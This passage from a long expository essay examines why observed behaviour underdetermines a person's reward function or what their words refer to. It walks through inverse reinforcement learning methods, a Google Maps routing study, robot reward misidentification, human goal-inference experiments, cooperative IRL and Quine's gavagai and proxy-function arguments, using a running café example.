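|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 | To be at the café and nowhere else |
| 0.85 | −1 | 0 | 1 | To leave home and reach the café |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | To reach the café |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Ben's behaviour is the same in every row. The penalty has some justification, since people may have simple goals more often than complicated ones, but nothing Ben does shows how heavy it should be. Choosing the largest margin is harder to justify because it assumes that Ben would lose as much as possible by dawdling, when many people are nearly indifferent between their options.

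Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the largest margin for a more modest purpose, which was to make a machine perform as well as the person, whatever her reward function was. They assumed that her reward is a weighted sum of known features, and compared policies by their *feature counts*. These are the average totals of each feature when following a policy, with later amounts discounted.

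Their algorithm starts with any policy. It finds the weights under which the person beats every policy tried so far by the largest margin, then works out the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It repeats this until the margin is close to zero.

Coffee and company are both 1 at the café and 0 at the library. Ana goes to the café on 88% of mornings, so her feature counts are both 0.88 per morning. If the first policy always goes to the library, its counts are both 0. The largest margin then comes from equal weights (0.71 each, because the algorithm limits the sum of their squares to 1). The best policy for these weights always goes to the café, so its counts are both 1. No weights make Ana better than both policies, so the algorithm stops. Using the café policy on 88% of mornings and the library policy on the rest reproduces her counts exactly.

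If $w$ stands for her true weights and $\mu$ for a list of feature counts, then

$$|w \cdot \mu_{\text{copy}} - w \cdot \mu_{\text{Ana}}| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mu_{\text{copy}} - \mu_{\text{Ana}} \rVert$$

When the counts match, the copy does as well as Ana by her own standards, even if she only cares about coffee. This is true whatever weights she has, so matching the counts doesn't show which weights are hers. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may not recover the true reward function.

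### Maximum entropy and priors

In the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The algorithm compares the person's feature counts with the model's and raises the weight of any feature whose count is higher for the person. It stops when the counts match.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents this method as a way to resolve the ambiguity of IRL. The method determines how likely each path is, but two sets of weights that give every path the same probability also give the same entropy, so entropy gives no basis for choosing between them.

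In Ana's case, the starting weights determine which goal the method picks. If both weights start at 0, the model has Ana going to the café half the time and collecting 0.38 too little of each feature, so both weights rise by the same amount and stop at 1. If coffee starts at 3 and company at 0, the model has her going 95% of the time, which is too often, so both weights fall by the same amount and stop at 2.5 and −0.5.

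Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method makes the choice openly. The observer gives each reward function a *prior* probability before seeing any behaviour, then multiplies it by the probability of the behaviour under that reward function and rescales the results to get a *posterior* probability. If two reward functions fit equally well, the behaviour's probability cancels:

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(R_2 \mid \text{behaviour})} = \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

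This ratio is the same after a million mornings as it was before the first. The prior can still carry information about Ana, for example if it comes from a survey of why people visit cafés. But a prior chosen for convenience is just another penalty. For instance, a bell curve centred on 0 has the same effect on the most probable weights as a penalty on their squares.

### Adversarial training and least squares

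Adversarial training uses two programs. One tries to copy the person, while the other, the critic, looks for a reward function under which the person does much better than the copy. If $J(\pi, r)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$, the two programs are solving

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r} \; J(\pi_{\text{person}}, r) - J(\pi, r)$$

When the copy is perfect, the difference is zero for every reward function. The critic's final reward function in this basic version is therefore whichever one it had when training stopped.

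Adding an entropy bonus for the copy makes the final reward function more informative. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, this version gives the same answer as choosing the reward function that makes the person's behaviour most probable. It still can't distinguish between reward functions that make the behaviour equally probable.

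They also prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the weights falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This does not solve the neighbour's problem, because they measure the error by how much the fit worsens as the weights change. A mistake about how to divide the value between coffee and company therefore counts as no error.

More recently, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use the formula that gives every reward function consistent with a noisy chooser's policy and choose the one with the smallest average squared reward, weighting each action by how often the person takes it. For Ana, this gives rewards of 0.24 for the café and −1.75 for the library. The gap is still 2, and her average reward is 0.88 × 0.24 − 0.12 × 1.75 ≈ 0.

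The rule gives everyone an average reward of zero. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the behaviour, and the constant that minimises the average square also makes the average zero. So a person who loves every day gets the same average as one who hates every day. Belomestny and colleagues say that their rule selects one representative of the reward functions that fit and does not remove the ambiguity. Its advantage is that a unique target lets them prove how quickly an estimate approaches it.

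### Dividing the credit between coffee and company

These choices affect the answer even in Ana's simple case. Coffee and company together are worth 2 to her, and every rule has to divide that 2 between them. Suppose Ben is at the café for half of each of her visits. The neighbour could record company as 1, because Ben was there, or as 0.5, because he was there half the time.

| Rule | Company recorded as 1 | Company recorded as 0.5 |
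|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared weights | Coffee 1, company 1 | Coffee 1.6, company 0.4 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | Any split in which neither is negative | Coffee 2, company 0 |

The first row shows how Abbeel and Ng's limit divides the credit. The maximum-entropy method gives the same split if both weights start at 0. The second row shows the split when Ng and Russell's penalty is applied to the weights. A feature recorded with a smaller number needs a larger weight to explain the same behaviour, so both rules give it less credit, and the second gives it none. With a Bayesian prior, the neighbour could get the opposite result. If he records company as 1 and thinks beforehand that its weight is likely to be about twice as far from 0 as coffee's, the most probable split (with bell-curve priors) is 0.4 for coffee and 1.6 for company.

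All of these answers fit Ana's old mornings perfectly. When Ben moved to the library, she went to the café 73% of the time. The equal split would have predicted 50%, the 1.6 to 0.4 split 77%, giving coffee all the credit 88%, and the prior that favoured company 23%. The 1.6 to 0.4 split came close only because the neighbour happened to write down 0.5.

### What the Google Maps study measured

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted a reward function to 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million more from other dates. The headline gain of 16 to 24% is in the percentage of trips that exactly follow the suggested route, which Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, calls the route match rate.

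For driving worldwide, the rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% figure was for scooters and other two-wheelers in a smaller set of cities, because the researchers had no worldwide data for them. The baseline was a hand-tuned formula that combined predicted travel time with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

This improvement required more than memorising trips, because the same rewards have to predict routes to any destination. The test therefore checks whether those rewards carry over to new journeys on the same roads.

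But models with different assumptions about how people choose routes predicted those routes almost equally well. In the test cities, a model in which drivers allow for noise along the whole journey matched 50.1% of car trips. A model in which they choose noisily at the next junction and expect to make the best choices afterwards matched 49.9%. The best model, with noise for the first ten steps only, matched 50.3%, but its lead over the next best fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). As Ben's waits in the market showed, models like these can attribute different rewards to the same behaviour.

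Much of the gain came from giving each stretch of road its own number, which accounts for nearly all of the 360 million parameters. In the test cities, the hand-tuned formula matched 42.7% of car trips. A model with only general weights, for things like distance and road type, matched 45.5%, and one with a number for each stretch matched 49.3%. The separate numbers improved the suggested route but did not improve the model's estimates of how often drivers take other routes. For the winning behavioural model, the log loss on recorded trips was 26.7 with the separate numbers and 3.9 with only the general weights (lower is better).

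The bonus an algorithm learns for a single stretch of road may not reflect what drivers like. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was almost never closed. Drivers used the road, so the algorithm gave the gated stretch a large bonus. This corrected the route, but it represented the drivers' knowledge that they could use the road as a preference for going through the gate. If someone later corrected the map but kept the bonus, the software would send drivers through the gate even when another road was better.

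More trips would not determine all of these numbers. Suppose we add a small bonus to every road into a city centre and subtract the same amount from every road out. Because the study doesn't discount later stretches of road, a trip through the centre gains the bonus and then loses it, and a trip that ends there gains it whichever route the driver takes. The choice of route therefore can't show whether drivers like being in the centre. The algorithm starts from the hand-tuned formula and penalises the absolute size of the separate numbers, so where the trips provide no evidence, the answer depends on both.

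Another problem is that the researchers recorded the trips while people were using the app for navigation. Someone who follows the app's directions without thinking looks like someone who prefers that route, so the model may partly be learning from the app's earlier suggestions. Barnes and colleagues warn that the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect travellers' true preferences, even though they tried to remove poor routes from the data.

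Rewards learned in one region predicted routes less accurately in another. The paper attributes this to local preferences, but it could also come from local map errors or from road features that the general weights leave out.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* argues that testing a model on more trips of the same kind shows only how well it predicts such trips. To show that the model has recovered travellers' preferences, researchers need to test it on an actual change, such as a toll or a road closure, or on simulated travellers whose preferences they already know. The review finds that there is still limited evidence from actual changes and from applying a model to another road network.

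### Rewards that latch on to the wrong feature

A robot can fail badly at a task even when the reward function it was trained on predicts choices well. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with comparisons instead of demonstrations. A simulated judge with a known reward function chose the better of two recorded robot movements, and a neural network learned a reward function from about 52,000 such choices. The researchers then trained a robot to maximise the learned reward.

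| Simulated task | Judge's choices predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward the direction instead of the closeness, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The learned reward function gave this behaviour a score of 277 and successful feeding only 124, so poor planning was not the cause.

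Unlike Ana's old mornings, when coffee and company always occurred together, the robot data contained some evidence about which features mattered. When Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features from the reaching task, such as the angles of the robot's joints, performance improved drastically, but accuracy at predicting the judge's choices rose only slightly. A practitioner who looked only at that accuracy would hardly have noticed the improvement in performance.

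*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake reward confusion and compares it to a failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. Those agents had trained on the correct reward, so even a perfectly inferred reward function would not have prevented the failure.

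An observer can also misinterpret places where nobody goes. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues simulated two kinds of walker on a grid of 36 squares, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks, neither of which could enter water. From 20 unlabelled paths, their algorithm inferred what each kind liked and which squares were forbidden to both. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless squares because no walker had visited them.

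The maximum-entropy model makes this mistake likely. The probabilities of all possible paths add up to 1, so forbidding an unvisited square removes competing paths and makes the observed ones more probable. The algorithm adds bans until the improvement falls below a threshold the researchers choose. A machine that followed the inferred bans would not cross those squares even if a new goal lay on the other side.

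### Reporting more than one answer

The neighbour can keep all the reward functions that fit, instead of choosing one, and work out the lowest and highest answers they give to any question about Ana. If he assumes that she dislikes neither coffee nor Ben, each is worth between 0 and 2 to her.

| Situation | Ana's chance of going to the café |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 88% |
| Ben stays at home | 50% to 88% |
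| Ben goes to the library | 12% to 88% |

The width of each range also shows him which mornings would be most useful to watch.

When a model has too many weights for this, a practitioner can report which combinations of weights the data determine. One way to find them, suggested by how Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure error, is to check how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change in each direction. After 100 mornings, the neighbour could report that coffee and company together are worth 2.0 to Ana, give or take about 0.6, and that the data don't determine the difference between their values.

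Reporting the whole posterior gives similar information. Barnes and colleagues note that some later versions of Bayesian IRL return only the most probable reward function, which discards the spread. The spread also depends on the prior. Suppose the neighbour has watched Ana long enough to know that the total is 2, and his priors for the two weights are independent bell curves centred on 0. His 95% range for the coffee weight is −1.8 to 3.8 if each prior has a standard deviation of 2, and 0.3 to 1.7 if each has a standard deviation of 0.5. The second range is narrower only because of his prior, so he should also report the prior and show how changing it affects the range.

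If the aim is to act for the person, the practitioner can offer a choice of policies instead. Abbeel and Ng suggest letting a machine's designer examine the policies their algorithm finds and pick one. With $k$ features, the designer needs to examine at most $k+1$ policies, at least one of which does about as well as the person by that person's own standards.

None of these calculations is easy with 360 million parameters. A simpler check is to fit the model several times with different starting points and penalties, then compare the predictions for a new toll or a closed road. If the predictions differ, the data do not determine which one is right. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the fits may share an assumption that nobody varied, such as the map.

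## How do people infer each other's goals, and does showing or telling help?

People infer each other's goals from far less behaviour than most algorithms need. If Ana sets off for the library, pats her pockets and turns back, a neighbour immediately concludes that she has forgotten something. Her movements would also fit a sudden wish to stay at home, or a desire to pat her pockets. The neighbour must be adding assumptions of his own to choose between these explanations so quickly.

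### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that an observer works out how a fairly rational person would pursue each possible goal, then checks which goal makes the observed actions most likely. Bayes' rule combines this with what the observer already believed:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment})\; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

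The first factor on the right comes from the noisy-choice model, with a small penalty for every step until the person reaches the goal. The second is the observer's prior. Suppose the neighbour initially thinks there is an 88% chance that Ana is going to the café and a 12% chance that she is going to the library. At the first corner she takes a turn that people take 90% of the time when heading for the library and 20% of the time when heading for the café. The probability of the library rises to 0.108/(0.108 + 0.176) ≈ 38%, and a second turn of the same kind raises it to 73%. He learns this fast because he is considering only two destinations.

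To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people films of a dot moving across a grid with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. They told the viewers that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. The films paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went round a solid wall, viewers rated A and B about equally likely at first, because the path was close to the shortest way to both. When the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, they rated B lower for the same path.

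In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives the average correlation between the viewers' ratings and the predictions of four models, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model assumes | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
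|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that sometimes changes | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the last move pointed towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model doesn't plan over the whole path, yet it did almost as well as the best one in the first experiment. The two models made similar predictions for most of the films. They differed when the latest move fitted both A and B but the dot had earlier gone round the wall instead of through the gap. Viewers then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-move rule made them about equally likely. So people use the whole path, though the evidence comes from a small number of films.

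In the third experiment, viewers began to expect a stop when the dot made a large detour, and expected one more strongly when it passed through the same square from several starting points. A single small detour did not convince them. Baker and colleagues also calculated which kind of goal made all the paths in each experiment most probable. In every experiment, that kind of goal also best matched the viewers' ratings. People seem to prefer a simple goal until the behaviour makes it too improbable.

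In the first experiment, the researchers gave the viewers some of these assumptions by telling them that each alien was moving towards a goal and marking the possible goals on the screen. This ruled out an alien that wanted to avoid A but was bad at it, the kind of explanation that Mindermann and Armstrong say behaviour alone can't exclude.

### The same action in a different situation

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, tested whether 14-month-olds interpret the same action differently depending on the circumstances. The infants watched a woman switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Her hands were free for 13 of the infants, and for the other 14 she was using them to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands used their own heads to switch on the lamp, compared with 21% of the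 others. On the usual interpretation, the infants reasoned that a woman with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, while a woman holding a blanket just wanted the light on.

Researchers in Leipzig later repeated the experiment and proposed a simpler explanation. According to the Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking*, the infants had probably been too distracted to copy the woman. It also reports that when the researchers gave infants five minutes to get used to the blanket, about 70% of them copied the head touch, so it no longer mattered whether the woman's hands were free. *Rationality or Resonance?* (Sperotto, 2012) contrasts the rational explanation with another, that watching an action activates the infant's own plan for making the same movement. On this account, infants copy what they can already do, whatever they think the woman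 wanted.

The replication seems to me a serious problem for the original interpretation. An infant who understood why the woman used her head should have understood it at least as well after a longer look at the blanket. But Baker and colleagues cite other work that supports early goal inference, in which infants of 6 to 12 months expected a moving shape to keep taking the most efficient route to its goal after the obstacles had changed. Adults certainly take such constraints into account, and don't conclude that Ben prefers tea when they see him order it in a café that has run out of coffee.

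### Agreement and accuracy

A model whose output has a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings can predict what observers will say, but the observers may still be wrong about the actor. In one of the films, the dot goes round the wall, ignores the gap and then turns towards B. Halfway along, viewers thought B unlikely, and the best model also rated it unlikely. When the dot turned, the model inferred that it had probably changed its goal. But the researchers had drawn this path as an indirect route to B from the start, so both the viewers and the model were wrong about what the film was designed to show.

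Observers who share a false assumption will agree as much as observers who share a true one. If Ana sets out to study but gives in to temptation when she passes a café, everyone who sees her go in may conclude that she set out for coffee. Baker and colleagues leave open how closely people's intuitive model of action matches how people actually act. They suggest that it may match well for simple navigation but may be simpler than reality elsewhere, as people's intuitions about physics are.

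Researchers can test how accurately people infer an actor's goal only if they know the goal independently. One way to ensure this is to give the actor a goal and pay them for reaching it.

### Showing and doing

In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) did this and added a second condition. Some participants only had to reach the goal, while others also knew that a partner would watch them and try to learn from what they did.

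The paper models showing by adding one more layer to goal inference. The person imagines what an observer would conclude from each path and favours the paths that lead to the right conclusion:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\text{path} \mid \text{goal}) = \frac{P_{\text{observer}}(\text{goal} \mid \text{path})^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\text{path}'} P_{\text{observer}}(\text{goal} \mid \text{path}')^{\alpha}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means she tries harder to be understood. Suppose a friend will see only Ana's first turn and thinks the café and the library are equally likely. The main street and a back lane are equally quick ways to the café, so when Ana is just going for coffee she takes each half the time. Someone heading for the library takes the main street 90% of the time and the lane 10%. If Ana takes the main street, the friend thinks the probability that she is going to the café is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 36%. If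 she takes the lane, it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%. When Ana wants the friend to know she is going to the café, she takes the lane 70% of the time with $\alpha = 1$ and about 99% of the time with $\alpha = 5$.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. For two of the goals, one route was more revealing than the other. People who were showing the goal took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just going there. They did this even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

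The second experiment used coloured squares. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and the 58 participants knew which. Those who only wanted to reach the goal took efficient routes, so an observer often couldn't tell whether they had avoided a colour because it was dangerous or because it was out of the way. Those who were showing walked over several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. They returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Both groups earned about the same, since extra steps on safe squares carried no penalty.

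Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard IRL algorithm that assumes the person is only pursuing a goal. It inferred the true rewards more accurately from the paths of people who were showing than from the others. Their detours supplied some of the variety that an observer would otherwise have to get by changing the environment.

However, the researchers did not allow the algorithm to assign a positive reward to any colour. Without that limit, it might have inferred that someone who walked back and forth over purple squares enjoyed them. A person who exaggerates to be understood can mislead an observer who takes the exaggeration literally.

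### Does the observer need to know?

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, tested this with human observers, who watched 464 recordings of people crossing the coloured squares. The researchers told only some observers that the person was trying to communicate. Watching someone who was showing raised the odds of judging a colour correctly by a factor of about 1.5, while being told that the person was communicating raised them by a factor of only 1.14. For an observer who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, these factors would raise accuracy to about 86% and 82% respectively.

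Another experiment in *Communication in Action* tested how well observers could infer a player's beliefs. Green squares could make a player jump over the next square. "Strong" ones worked three times out of four and "weak" ones once in four. People who were showing whether the squares were strong or weak jumped more often, and more of their jumps risked landing on a red square that cost 10 points. A risky jump is informative even if it fails, because nobody who wanted points would try it without expecting it to work. The observer can infer the player's belief from the jump because he already knows her goal. Showing more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling observers that the player was showing had no detectable effect.

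Knowing that an action is meant to inform may matter more when the action otherwise looks pointless. Ho and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman in which an experimenter who was tidying up put a block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. He either seemed to drop the block by accident, placed it deliberately without comment, or said "Look, watch this" before placing it. The children then got similar blocks that weren't magnetic. Four-year-olds tried hardest to pick up paperclips with them if he had told them to watch. When he hadn't, whether the action looked deliberate or accidental made no detectable difference. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

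### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a version of IRL in which the person knows that a machine is learning from her. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the person and the machine act in the same environment and share her reward function, but only she knows what it is. They look for the pair of policies that maximises

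$$E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_\theta(s_t, a_t^{\text{person}}, a_t^{\text{machine}})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for what only the person knows. Her actions can depend on $\theta$. The machine's can depend only on what it has observed, including her earlier actions.

The best pair of policies for a person and a machine may require the person to do something that would otherwise be a mistake. Suppose Ana values coffee, her favourite drink, at 10. She values either tea or juice at 8 and the other at nothing. The machine has all this information except which of the two she likes, and it treats both as equally likely. From tomorrow the café will have no coffee, and the machine will fetch her drinks for ten mornings. If Ana orders coffee today, she gets 10 now and an average of 4 on each later morning, because the machine has to guess, for a total of 50. If she orders the 8-point drink today,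 the machine can bring it every morning, and she gets 8 + 80 = 88.

Ordinary IRL would treat her tea order as evidence of what she most wanted today. A machine using it might infer that her tastes had changed and keep bringing tea after the coffee was back, which would leave her 2 worse off each morning. The cooperative machine avoids this mistake because it takes into account why she ordered tea.

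This works only if each side knows how the other will interpret and respond to its actions. If Ana doesn't realise that the machine is learning, she will order coffee as usual. The shared reward also removes any reason to mislead, so the model doesn't fit the poacher who stays out of the north to fool a ranger. Ana can also show only what her actions allow. If Ben is at the café every morning, walking there won't show whether she wants coffee or company, but she could tell the machine.

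### Telling instead of showing

*Show or Tell?* (2020) compared teaching by language with teaching by demonstration in a cooperative game. Language suffered more when the teacher and the learner perceived things differently, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. If Ana says "the green cup" to someone who can't distinguish green from red, pointing to it would work better. But she would struggle to demonstrate that she likes Ben's company except before nine in the morning.

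A person can also tell an observer what she wants by comparing two courses of action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out what different kinds of data leave undetermined, including demonstrations and comparisons between paths. Let $G(A)$ be the discounted total reward along path $A$. If Ana compares paths according to the noisy-choice model, then

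$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = G(A) - G(B)$$

Asking people to compare an action's possible outcomes can show how they value one relative to another, which watching them can't do. Ana's walks fitted rewards of 1 for the café and 0 for the closed road, but also −99 and 900, or 101 and −900. The neighbour could ask Ana whether she would rather arrive at the café or find the road closed. She would choose the café 73% of the time under the first pair of rewards, almost never under the second and almost always under the third. Her answers would remove the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, at least for outcomes the neighbour can ask about.

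Potential shaping is harder to remove. It changes the total reward for every complete path from home by the same amount, so it can't be detected by comparing whole mornings that start at home, but it can be by comparing parts of a morning. In the simplest version of Ben's walk, he gets 1 for stepping into the café and 0 for every other step. A potential of 5 at the market raises his reward for setting out from 0 to 4.5. If the neighbour asks him to compare one step towards the market with one moment of standing at home, he should choose each half the time under the true rewards, but the step 99% of the time under the altered ones.

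Comparisons between single steps determine the rewards except for a constant added to all of them, and comparing a single step with a pair of steps determines that constant. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding $c$ to every reward adds $c$ to the single step's total and $1.9c$ to the pair's, so the answers change unless $c$ is 0. In principle, comparisons between parts of paths can therefore identify every reward they cover.

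This works only if Ben takes the question literally. He may instead count the café he could go on to as part of a step's value. If he expects to choose best afterwards, setting out is then worth 0.9 and standing still 0.81, under both the true and the altered rewards. He chooses the step 52% of the time in either case, so the neighbour learns no more than he would by watching Ben walk. An observer who doesn't know which question Ben is answering may therefore infer the wrong rewards from sincere answers.

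Skalse and colleagues recommend considering what the data leave ambiguous together with how the inferred reward function will be used. For example, suppose a person's choices are partly random, and a friend only wants to plan that person's mornings in the same streets. The friend needs no extra information to resolve the ambiguity.

Comparisons can also cover situations that have not happened. The neighbour could ask Ana whether she would prefer coffee without Ben or Ben without coffee, instead of waiting for Ben to move to the library. But her answer, like Alice's about the poker hand, helps only if she knows what she wants and tries to say it. She must also mean the same by her words as he does.

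### Judging what she has not seen

Ana's answers can be sincere and still mislead if she doesn't know what she is comparing. Suppose a friend fetches her coffee and leaves it on the doorstep. She values a cup he paid for at 2, a cup he took from someone else's table at −4, and no cup at 0. She can't tell where a cup came from, but thinks 5% are stolen. A cup on the doorstep is therefore worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 4 = 1.7 to her on average, and she prefers it to no cup 85% of the time.

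If the neighbour assumes Ana is judging only the cup, he will conclude any cup is worth 1.7 to her. A helper who acted on this would steal coffee whenever stealing was easier than queueing. If Ana trusted her friend completely, her answers would contain no information about how much she minds theft, however many comparisons she made.

Leon Lang and Patrick Forré studied this problem in 2025 and proposed modelling what the person believes about the events she is judging. In general, she values an observation $o$ at

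$$\sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, G(\tau)$$

where $B(\tau \mid o)$ is the probability that she gives to path $\tau$ after seeing $o$. Her answers determine only these averages. If changing the rewards leaves every average the same, no comparison between the things she sees can reveal the change.

More varied observations can help. Suppose the friend sometimes leaves a receipt, which makes Ana certain that he paid. She prefers those cups to no cup 88% of the time, so a paid-for cup is worth 2. If the neighbour knows that she suspects 5% of the other cups, he can solve 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × $x$ = 1.7 and find that a stolen cup is worth −4.

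The neighbour has to be right about how many cups she suspects are stolen, though. If she suspected 10%, she would value a cup without a receipt at 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. If he still assumed 5%, he would infer that a stolen cup was worth −10 to her, and would think she minded theft two and a half times as much as she does.

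## Why do some philosophers hold that behaviour does not fix what words refer to?

When Ana says she wants coffee, the neighbour assumes that her word "coffee" refers to coffee. He has heard her use it for years, always as he would use it himself. Several philosophers have argued that everything she has said and done, and everything she would say and do in any other situation, fits other referents just as well.

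Such arguments can support two different conclusions. *Underdetermination* means that the evidence does not decide between several answers, though one of them may be true. *Indeterminacy* means that no fact makes any one of them the true answer. For example, the number of hairs Julius Caesar had on the day he died is underdetermined, because there was a number but nobody will ever know it, while the number Hamlet had is indeterminate, because he is fictional and no fact settles it.

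### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unfamiliar language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker of the language says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that it means "rabbit". To test this, he asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. Even for this, he has to know the words for "yes" and "no". Quine suggests that he repeat the speaker's own remarks back and take the usual answer to mean "yes".

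Suppose the tests show that the speaker agrees to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?". Quine accepts that the linguist has then matched the two sentences, but he denies that this matches the two words. "Gavagai" might refer to rabbits, to rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life) or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a stage and some parts of it, so the speaker would agree in the same situations whichever of these the word referred to. Pointing doesn't help, because nobody can point to a rabbit without also pointing to a stage and a part.

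The linguist could try asking about sameness. If a rabbit goes behind a bush and comes out again, it is the same rabbit but a different stage. To ask whether it is the same gavagai, though, he has to use the local word for "same", and he could have translated that word differently too:

| Local expression | If "gavagai" refers to rabbits | If it refers to rabbit stages | If it refers to rabbit parts |
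|---|---|---|---|
| "Same" | is the same rabbit as | is a stage of the same rabbit as | is a part of the same rabbit as |
| "Two gavagai" | two rabbits | stages of two rabbits | parts of two rabbits |

The speaker's answers fit every column. Questions about sameness and number can settle what "gavagai" refers to only after the linguist has decided what several other words mean, and he can change all of those translations together. If he chooses the column with whole rabbits, he is sensibly assuming that the speaker is enough like him to have a short word for whole animals, but that assumption doesn't come from the speaker's answers.

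### Why Quine thinks there is nothing to find

So far, this shows only that the evidence underdetermines what words refer to, and scientists routinely accept theories that their evidence underdetermines. Quine believed in molecules, even though he thought that someone who knew every truth about ordinary objects could not work out every truth about molecules. In 1968 Noam Chomsky objected that translation is in the same position as physics, so Quine had no reason to treat translation more harshly.

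Quine replied that translation has an additional problem. Even if we had the correct theory of nature and knew the state of every particle, including those in the speaker's brain, he thought we could still translate "gavagai" in any of the three ways. He also held that any real difference must be a physical difference somewhere, so if the physical facts are the same whichever translation we choose, there is no fact about which one is right.

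Many of Quine's critics agree with him that facts about meaning must depend on physical facts, but disagree about which physical facts matter. Quine counted only how speakers are disposed to respond to what they see and hear, because children have nothing else to learn a language from. A critic can accept this about learning and still think that what a word such as "rabbit" refers to depends on the word's history, or on what rabbits are like.

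Quine also applied his conclusion to his own language. In *Ontological Relativity* (1969), he argued that we can say what a word refers to only relative to some other language whose words we take at face value. For example, when we say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, we use the word "rabbit" again.

### Exchanging every object

Quine's gavagai example depends on a few related kinds of thing. A more general argument uses *proxy functions*. A proxy function assigns each object its own stand-in, and the interpreter takes every word to be about the stand-ins. In *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, Reynolds calls this Quine's favourite argument that behaviour does not fix what words refer to.

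Suppose Ana, Ben and Ana's sister Clara are at a round table. Ben sits on Ana's left, Clara on Ben's left, and Ana on Clara's left. Ana and Ben are drinking coffee, Clara is drinking tea, and Ana is paying for Ben. Each person's stand-in is whoever sits on their left.

| Expression | Usual reference | Reference after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana" | Ana | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Clara |
| "Clara" | Clara | Ana |
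| "is drinking coffee" | Ana and Ben | Ben and Clara |
| "is paying for" | Ana for Ben | Ben for Clara |

"Ana is drinking coffee" is still true, because "Ana" now refers to Ben and the predicate now applies to him. "Clara is drinking coffee" is still false, because "Clara" now refers to Ana and the predicate doesn't apply to her. "Ana is paying for Ben" is also still true. "Everyone is drinking coffee" is still false, but now because of Ana rather than Clara.

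This works for any number of objects. Let $f(a)$ be the stand-in for object $a$, and let $f(F)$ be the set of stand-ins for the objects in $F$. Because no two objects share a stand-in,

$$f(a) \in f(F) \iff a \in F$$

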